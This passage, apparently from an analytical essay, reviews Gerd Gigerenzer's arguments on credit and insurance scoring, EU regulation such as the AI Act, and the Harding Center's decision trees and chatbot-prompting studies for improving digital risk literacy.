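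An insurer that sells several kinds of policy could start merging customer data across them. SVRV's example is Generali, which offered discounts or rewards based on customer data in life, disability, car and home insurance. Generali had announced no plans to merge these data, but it is easy to think of reasons to do so. Careless drivers have accidents that cost health insurers money, and people at high risk of a heart attack may be more likely to crash. In the council's representative survey, a third of adults could imagine merging car and health scores, because they thought it fair or expected to benefit.

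Consent protects people less than it seems. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it record their driving. The best drivers sign up first, so the insurer can infer that the remaining customers are worse on average and charge them more. The next-best drivers then have a reason to sign up, and so on, until only the worst drivers still keep their data private. The SVRV calls this the unravelling effect. It is a bigger problem for Gigerenzer than people's willingness to sell their data for little money, because it would occur even if everybody fully understood the deal.

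In 2018 this was still far off. Only 16 of about 90 German car insurers offered telematics tariffs, which are based on recorded driving, and at some of them fewer than 1% of customers had one. Most health insurers with bonus programmes reported that fewer than 10% of their members took part.

A minority of Germans would welcome a state system. Almost 10% favoured one in the council's survey, and ERGO (2022) found 20% in favour, with support at 28% among people aged 18 to 30 and 37% among civil servants. The surveys used different methods, so the gap does not mean that support doubled. Most Germans still reject the idea, although ERGO reports that opposition fell slightly between two online surveys, from 68% in 2019 to 64% in 2022.

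### The five demands

The 2018 article makes five demands:

1. Scoring companies should tell consumers, clearly and accessibly, every feature that counts towards their score and its weight.
2. An independent body should measure how well credit scores predict, both overall and for particular groups, so that unjustified discrimination comes to light.
3. Regulators and consumer groups should expose scores that do not serve their stated purpose.
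4. The government should create a digital agency whose statisticians and computer scientists support the existing regulators.
5. Lawmakers and regulators should watch for commercial super-scores and prevent them early.

The first demand mainly concerns Schufa. Its score can determine whether an online shop lets someone pay after delivery, and whether a landlord or bank accepts them. Yet two in three Germans wrongly thought that their occupation and wealth affected the score. They had little chance of finding out, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that credit agencies do not have to explain how they calculate a score.

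The council's majority wanted companies to disclose only the essential features, with their weights where possible, without revealing trade secrets. Gigerenzer and his co-authors went further because they expected endless arguments about what was essential.

Regulators had trouble checking the scores on consumers' behalf. German law required only a "scientifically recognised" statistical method, and such a method still gives bad predictions when the data are bad. A spokesman for one state's data protection authority admitted that the authority lacked the expertise to assess the algorithms and could only check whether expert reports were plausible. The credit agencies commissioned and paid for these reports. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to the years before the financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their products.

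Health insurers' bonus programmes are the evidence for the third demand. They are supposed to encourage healthy behaviour, but only 8 of the 45 the council examined rewarded not smoking, while all 45 rewarded cancer screening. Heavy smoking shortens life by up to ten years. Screening adds a few days at best, according to the article, although a test can reduce deaths from one cancer without visibly changing average life expectancy. Generali's programme could give more points for shopping regularly at a certain online supermarket than for not smoking.

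Gigerenzer and his co-authors conclude that the programmes often serve to attract and keep customers. Another reason so few programmes reward not smoking may be that it is hard to verify. A doctor can confirm that a screening took place, but the insurer has to trust customers who say they don't smoke. That difficulty does not justify awarding points for tests of doubtful benefit.

### Trade secrets and gaming

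Credit agencies object that their formula is a trade secret. Gigerenzer and his co-authors reply that companies could keep their source code and internal organisation to themselves, so competitors could not copy the calculation. But anyone who knows all the features and weights has nearly the whole formula, because the German agencies used logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Elsewhere in the article, Gigerenzer and his co-authors propose feeding made-up cases into an algorithm to see what it predicts, and there they call the damage to trade secrets an open question. Their better argument is that a competitor could not build a business on the formula alone and would also need Schufa's records on people's debts and payments.

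They also note that insurers already disclose the features and weights in their driving and health programmes. But these insurers want to change their customers' behaviour, so they have to say what counts, whereas a credit agency mainly wants to predict behaviour. Despite such disclosure, Rebitschek (2021), in *Informiert mit Scoring-Systemen auseinandersetzen*, reports that experts could not find a single telematics tariff whose description allowed a full comparison of benefits and harms.

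The other objection is that people who know the rules will game them. Gigerenzer and his co-authors answer that society should be pleased if people pay their bills on time or drive more carefully to improve a score. Gaming is a problem only when a score relies on features that don't cause the outcome, such as when a health programme rewards people for joining a gym rather than exercising. An American field experiment cited by SVRV supports them. People who knew their credit score paid late less often and had better scores a year later.

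This answer works for health and driving, but less well for credit. A feature can predict repayment without causing it, and if an agency dropped all such features, its predictions would probably get worse. Some reliable borrowers would then be refused. Openness may still be worth these errors, but Gigerenzer and his co-authors are wrong to dismiss the objections as pretexts.

### Judging an algorithm's errors

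Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany how often algorithms make mistakes. They asked how many of 100 insolvent people Schufa would mistake for solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable. They also asked about the opposite error, and about other algorithms that assess offenders, job applicants and health behaviour.

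Schufa reports an accuracy of 0.81 for its score, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average answer implied almost the same accuracy, 0.80, but 45.5% of respondents overestimated the score's accuracy and 33% underestimated it. The paper's statement that most people underestimate the errors is therefore not true of credit scoring. It is true of COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, because 61% overestimated that program's accuracy. Gigerenzer's view that the public is too impressed by algorithms fits some Germans, especially the better educated, but many others are too pessimistic.

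Respondents expected errors in about 20% to 30% of cases but would accept only 5% to 7%. Even these lower error rates would hurt many reliable customers. About 21 in 1,000 people default within a year. A credit score with error rates this low would catch 20 of them but also wrongly flag 58 of the 979 who pay, so about three in four flagged people would be reliable. Published error rates would therefore need careful explanation, or people would greatly overestimate how likely a flagged customer is to default.

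### Law and practice since 2018

European law now meets much of the fifth demand. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring by companies as well as governments, with no exception for people who consent. The ban applies when an AI system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the rating leads to worse treatment that is either in an unrelated area of life or out of proportion to what they did.

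This would rule out the system Gigerenzer described in China, but it might not stop an insurer from merging car and health scores. The insurer could argue that the two areas are related, because crashes injure people, and that withholding a discount is not worse treatment. A simple points table may not count as AI. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal, though the Act classes it as high-risk and will impose requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight.

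Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice bear on the first demand. In December 2023 the court decided that Schufa's score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and EU data protection law allows such decisions only under certain conditions. The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If a company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the company's interests against the customer's. This is closer to the council majority's position than to Gigerenzer's, because companies still don't have to publish every feature and weight.

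Schufa voluntarily went further in 2026, when it introduced a new score based on twelve published criteria, including payment problems, the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their current address. Each criterion earns points, and the total lies between 100 and 999. Occupation and wealth do not count. Schufa's old appeal to trade secrets is much less convincing now that it has published what it used to keep hidden. But people could game some of the criteria, for example by keeping an old credit card they don't use, which would not make them any better at repaying debts.

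Other credit agencies do not have to follow Schufa's example. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-scoring* (2023), the German consumer federation vzbv called for more transparency and a central unit to support regulators, much like the digital agency that Gigerenzer and his co-authors had wanted five years earlier. In a later paper, apparently from December 2025, vzbv was still asking for a law to make scores understandable, fair and correct across the market.

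## Digital risk literacy and the Harding Center's tools

Schufa's published criteria help only people who can understand them. Gigerenzer's remedy for this and many other digital problems is digital risk literacy. For him, it involves controlling one's own attention, checking who is behind a piece of information, and knowing enough statistics to judge an algorithm.

Gigerenzer has long worried about attention, and he discussed "digital self-control" in a written statement to the German parliament (Gigerenzer, 2010). He cited a 2005 survey of 4,000 people in which 41% read email first thing in the morning and 25% could not go more than three days without it. He wants parents to set an example and schools to teach habits like his doctoral student's rule of opening email three times a day. The rule is fairly easy to follow because it removes the temptation instead of asking the student to resist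 it all day. It would work less well for a group chat in which friends expect a reply within minutes.

His former Max Planck colleague Ralph Hertwig makes a similar case in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Selbstregulation gegen Kontrollverlust* (2026). Hertwig argues that companies design social media to capture attention, so bans are often not enough and pupils also need knowledge and simple mental tools.

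The main tool for checking sources is lateral reading. The Max Planck Society explains that professional fact-checkers open another browser tab and search for whoever runs the website, whereas schools teach pupils to examine a text carefully from beginning to end. Lateral reading works because the owner of a site controls everything on it but not what other people write about it.

The statistics are mostly simple. In an example from the Harding Center for Risk Literacy, a new drug is reported to cut heart attacks by 40%, which could mean a fall from 100 to 60 per 1,000 people or from 10 to 6. Someone who hears that a program identifies 95% of future offenders should ask how many harmless people it flags. Gigerenzer also warns of the "Russian Tank Fallacy", named after a story, which may be a legend, about a program that seemed to recognise Russian tanks but had learned some incidental difference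 between the photographs. Programs do make such errors, and a good way to catch them is to test the program on new cases from the place where people will use it.

### Do 90% of digital natives fail?

In his December 2025 editorial for the European Research Council, Gigerenzer wrote that as many as 90% of digital natives, people who grew up with the internet, do not know how to judge a website's trustworthiness or tell a fact from an opinion. He cited "studies worldwide" without naming them. The claims about judging websites and telling facts from opinions probably come from different sources.

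The part about websites closely matches research at Stanford University. In *Students’ Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave 3,446 American high school students six tasks and a live internet connection. When the students investigated a website that promised factual reports on climate science, 96% did not discover its ties to the fossil fuel industry. Two-thirds could not tell news stories from ads on a popular homepage. Over half accepted an anonymous Facebook video as strong evidence of American voter fraud. The video showed Russia, and only three students discovered this, according to the Digital Inquiry Group's *National Study of High School Students’ Digital Skills Paints Worrying Portrait*. Nieman Lab quotes the researchers' summary: "Ninety percent received no credit on four of six tasks."

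The number is based on real data, but from only one country. Education Week (2019) reports that the students came from 16 school districts and were not a nationally representative sample, though they roughly matched the demographics of American schools. The Hechinger Report describes a similar result from an earlier Stanford study, in which 93% of the college students tested failed to flag a lobbyist's website as biased.

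The part about facts and opinions probably comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. According to the OECD's *PISA 2018 Insights and Interpretations* (2021), fewer than one in ten students could distinguish fact from opinion "based on implicit cues". This is the share who reached the top two reading levels, which involve long and abstract texts. In a more direct PISA task, students read a blog post that referred to a book review and sorted statements from the review into facts and opinions. Cheney's *Fact vs Opinion* estimates that 47% managed it. That means about half of 15-year-olds failed, which is bad but far below 90%.

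Results also depend on how hard the questions are. In a German study by the think tank interface, at least 59% of respondents correctly judged how neutral or trustworthy various sources were. For example, 65% recognised that the head of a flight-booking website was not a neutral author on flying, though only half could name the conflict of interest.

Gigerenzer's underlying point, that growing up with technology doesn't make people good at judging what they find online, has stronger support. heise online's *Meta-analysis* reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development combined many American studies and found that younger adults were worse than older ones at telling true from false information online. Young people may also overrate their own habits. In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, 83% of students said they check the credibility of sources, but almost half of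 these also said they trust common sense over scientific evidence. Researchers watched the Stanford students instead of asking them about their habits, and found that they rarely checked anything outside the page.

Teaching seems to help. Sam Wineburg, one of the Stanford researchers, wrote in Education Week (2023) that pupils in Lincoln, Nebraska, whose teachers had taught them lateral reading nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices compared with pupils in ordinary classes. In a Canadian study, seven hours of lessons led to a sixfold increase in the use of fact-checking techniques. These are relative increases, so if almost nobody checked sources at first, most pupils may still not check them after the lessons. Even so, Wineburg mentions similar results from Sweden, Germany and Italy, and the lessons take only a few hours.

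### The Harding Center

The Harding Center began in 2009 with a donation from David Harding, a London investment manager, and was originally attached to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. It is now based at Brandenburg Medical School and remains linked to the University of Potsdam. Its stated purpose is to help people make informed decisions and to help experts communicate facts clearly. Much of its work is about medicine, including fact boxes that show a treatment's benefits and harms in plain numbers.

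The Harding Center for Risk Literacy's most ambitious attempt to put digital risk literacy into practice is RisikoAtlas ("risk atlas"), a project funded by Germany's consumer protection ministry. The center released the project's tools in November 2019 as printable graphics and a phone app. They cover about a dozen problems, including fake online shops, insurance tariffs based on recorded driving, the data that apps collect, and personalised prices. The center's *Consumer Empowerment* describes the main audience as people who advise consumers, not consumers themselves.

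Most of the tools are fast-and-frugal trees, which are decision aids made up of a few yes-or-no questions answered in order. At every question except the last, one answer settles the decision and the other leads to the next question. At the last question, either answer settles it. The design follows from Gigerenzer's research on heuristics.

### How to build a tree

In *Boosting Consumers*, Rebitschek (2024) explains the method step by step. The developers first decide exactly what the tree should detect. The health tree assesses whether a web page gives readers what they need to make an informed decision, not whether the treatment is any good.

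They then collect cases, which for the health tree were 662 pieces of information from German-language websites. Laypeople had found 175 of these by searching for set topics such as ovarian cancer screening. The team deliberately added pages from sites that claim to follow a German guideline for evidence-based health information.

The next step is to list cues, features of a page that might indicate its quality. A layperson must be able to check each cue in reasonable time. The team collected cues from two existing quality standards and had 65 left after removing duplicates. Coders then record which cues each page has.

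Three experts judged each health page, and the middle judgement became its label. The experts did not see the list of cues. Otherwise they might have simply worked through it, and the tree would have learned to predict the result of a checklist instead of an expert's opinion.

Software then compares the cues with the labels and discards those that predict no better than random numbers. The team also dropped cues that people found hard to understand. This left ten cues, and the final tree uses four. Developers can order the cues by how well each one predicts the label. They build the tree on some of the cases, perhaps two-thirds, and test it on the rest to see whether it also works on cases it wasn't built from. Finally, they run a randomised experiment to find out whether the tree helps its intended users.

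Suppose a woman is considering an ultrasound scan for ovarian cancer and reads on a clinic's page that early detection saves lives. The first question in the tree is whether the page gives numbers for how often specific benefits and harms occur. It gives none, so she gets a warning immediately and can close the page, however professional it looks. Another page shows how many of 1,000 women die of ovarian cancer with and without screening, and how many have an unnecessary operation after a false alarm. This page passes the first question, so she continues with the others, including whether the page discusses the quality of the studies behind its numbers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Gesundheit, Finanzen und Onlinehandel* (2019) quotes Rebitschek as saying that the questions take only a few seconds to answer.

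### How accurate the trees are

Rebitschek gives results for three trees. For the news tree, "poor" items are any texts that break the professional standards of a news report, including opinion pieces and satire.

| Tree | Cases | Poor items it catches | Good items it passes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health information | 662 | 9 in 10 | 6 in 10 | 0.74 |
| Investment offers | 693 | 7 in 10 | 8 in 10 | 0.78 |
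| News or opinion | 558 | 9 in 10 | just over 6 in 10 | 0.76 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates. For the health tree this is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, which matches the reported 0.74 apart from rounding. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when most items are poor. If 80 of 100 pages were poor, a tool that warned against everything would be right 80% of the time but useless. Its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

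The same example shows how far to trust the health tree. It would flag 72 of the 80 poor pages and pass the other 8. It would also pass 12 of the 20 good pages and flag the other 8. This means 72 of its 80 warnings would be right, but only 12 of its 20 passes. Where most pages are poor, the tree is good for ruling pages out, but people should not treat a pass as proof that a page is good.

### What happened when people used them

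The controlled experiments had 204 participants with an average age of 40. In the health experiment, people searched the internet freely, and independent experts rated what they found on a four-point scale where lower is better. The average rating was 2.7 without the tree and 2.4 with it, a modest improvement.

In the news experiment, participants classified 20 texts, and the tree raised their accuracy from 74% to 78%. Most of the gain came from recognising real news, where accuracy rose from 74% to 83%, so the tree did not simply make people more suspicious. Participants don't seem to have followed it strictly, since it had correctly identified only a little over 60% of real news texts when its developers tested it. In those tests it was also hardly more accurate than the participants were without help. The tree may help by reminding people what to look for. After a short delay, 85% of those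 who used it could recall all of its cues.

The investment experiment had the most disappointing results. Experts judged that 385 of the 490 offers participants found did not allow an informed decision, and an early version of the tree did not help people find the better ones. It did make them more cautious, lowering the median amount they would hypothetically invest from €1,000 to €500 for retirement and from €2,500 to €1,000 for building wealth. Caution is probably sensible when so many offers are poor. But people who put less money into the same bad investment have not become much better at choosing, and those who save too little for old age are worse off.

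These effects are small and were measured soon after people saw the tree. But the center did at least test its tools. Rebitschek and Gigerenzer (2020) compared other German-language checklists for health information and found no known user testing for several, including one from a public institute for quality in health care. Rebitschek argues that without such tests, nobody knows whether a more accurate tool exists.

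Rebitschek also acknowledges the trees' limits. Cues lose their predictive value as websites change, so someone has to keep updating the trees. Providers can game a published tree by adding the cues it uses. A clinic could add a few numbers and a sentence about study quality without making its page any more honest, and a chatbot can now write that text in seconds. Rebitschek recommends cues causally connected to quality, but honest numbers look much like dishonest ones to a layperson. He concludes that the most important step is for regulators to examine the algorithms that select and personalise what people see.

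A sceptic could add that people who use the tree are also following an algorithm's instructions. Rebitschek accepts that every such tool sets norms. The tree differs from technological paternalism because users can see all four questions, disagree with them and eventually do without it.

### Asking chatbots better questions

Many people now put their health questions to a chatbot, and a decision tree for judging web pages is of limited use for judging its answers. The center has therefore tested whether people can get better answers by asking better questions. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) sent 2,160 prompts about breast and prostate cancer screening to three chatbot models. Some prompts asked vaguely about disadvantages, while others asked for the absolute effect, such as the number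 of people harmed. Better-informed prompts led to better answers, but even with the best prompts, the ChatGPT and Gemini models scored less than half the possible points for evidence-based information.

The researchers then asked 300 adults, recruited to resemble the British population, to look up one of the two kinds of screening with up to four prompts. Half first read the OARS rule, a reminder to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how "steady" (how likely) these are. Without the rule, people typed a median of about seven words per prompt, and the answers scored 17% of the possible points on one scoring scheme and 13% on the other. The rule improved the answers but accounted for only 4% to 5% of the variation in scores.

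The scores were low partly because participants were looking for general information on screening, while two-thirds of the points on one scheme depended largely on details about a particular test. The models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a Mistral model from early 2024) were also far weaker than the chatbots of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what people get today. The link between question and answer may still hold with newer models, since somebody who never asks about harms may not hear much about them.

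A company could solve this by building the OARS rule into the chatbot's hidden instructions. Rebitschek and colleagues see that this would help people who ignore optional advice, but they worry that users would become less involved in their own decisions. Gigerenzer and the paternalists disagree over the same issue. The built-in rule seems clearly better for undisputed facts, such as how many lives a screening test saves, because everybody gets the number. But it is up to the patient to decide whether a small chance of avoiding death is worth a larger chance of unnecessary surgery, and a good answer from the chatbot would leave that question open.

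An Australian trial tested a different skill, knowing when not to ask ChatGPT. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 592 ChatGPT users without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images, or neither. They asked participants how likely they were to use ChatGPT for various health questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. For riskier questions, such as interpreting a blood test or deciding whether to see a doctor, the average rating was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For safer questions, such as learning about a condition, it was about 3.9 in all three groups.

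This is encouraging, because the lesson made people more selective instead of putting them off chatbots altogether. But the researchers measured intentions, not behaviour, and they wrote the lesson for the ChatGPT of 2023 and 2024. If chatbots have since become good at explaining blood tests, the lesson now steers people away from useful help. The researchers expect the necessary skills to keep changing. Lessons about AI become outdated, as the trees' cues do, but probably faster.

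### Who should do the work

All of these tools leave individuals to protect themselves from problems that companies created. Few people will work through a dozen decision trees, and those who do will probably need them least. In the center's chatbot experiment, better-educated participants got better information. In PISA 2025, the OECD found that advantaged students were more likely to have opportunities to learn about AI at school. Literacy also does little about harms that no individual can avoid, such as the higher insurance premium a driver pays for sensibly keeping their data private.

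This objection is strong against Gigerenzer's 2017 essay, which called for investment in people and did not mention regulation, but weaker against his later work. In 2018 he asked for a digital agency to support regulators, and in the December 2025 editorial he names "informing, educating, and regulating" as the pillars of a democratic digital space. He and Rebitschek also see literacy as a way to get better rules, since voters who understand how algorithms work can take part in the debate about them. That is plausible, but the experiments tested whether people judge web pages better, not whether they become more active citizens.

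Regulation can also open up information that people cannot get through skill alone. A careful reader can find out who runs a website but not what a platform recommends to millions of other people. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now lets vetted researchers request such data from large platforms and search engines, for example to study how misinformation spreads or how somebody might influence an election. Gigerenzer supports this and describes a pilot project in which researchers funded by the European Research Council tested the application process with national regulators. He also warns that getting and keeping access takes time and money, so researchers at well-funded institutions may be the first to benefit.
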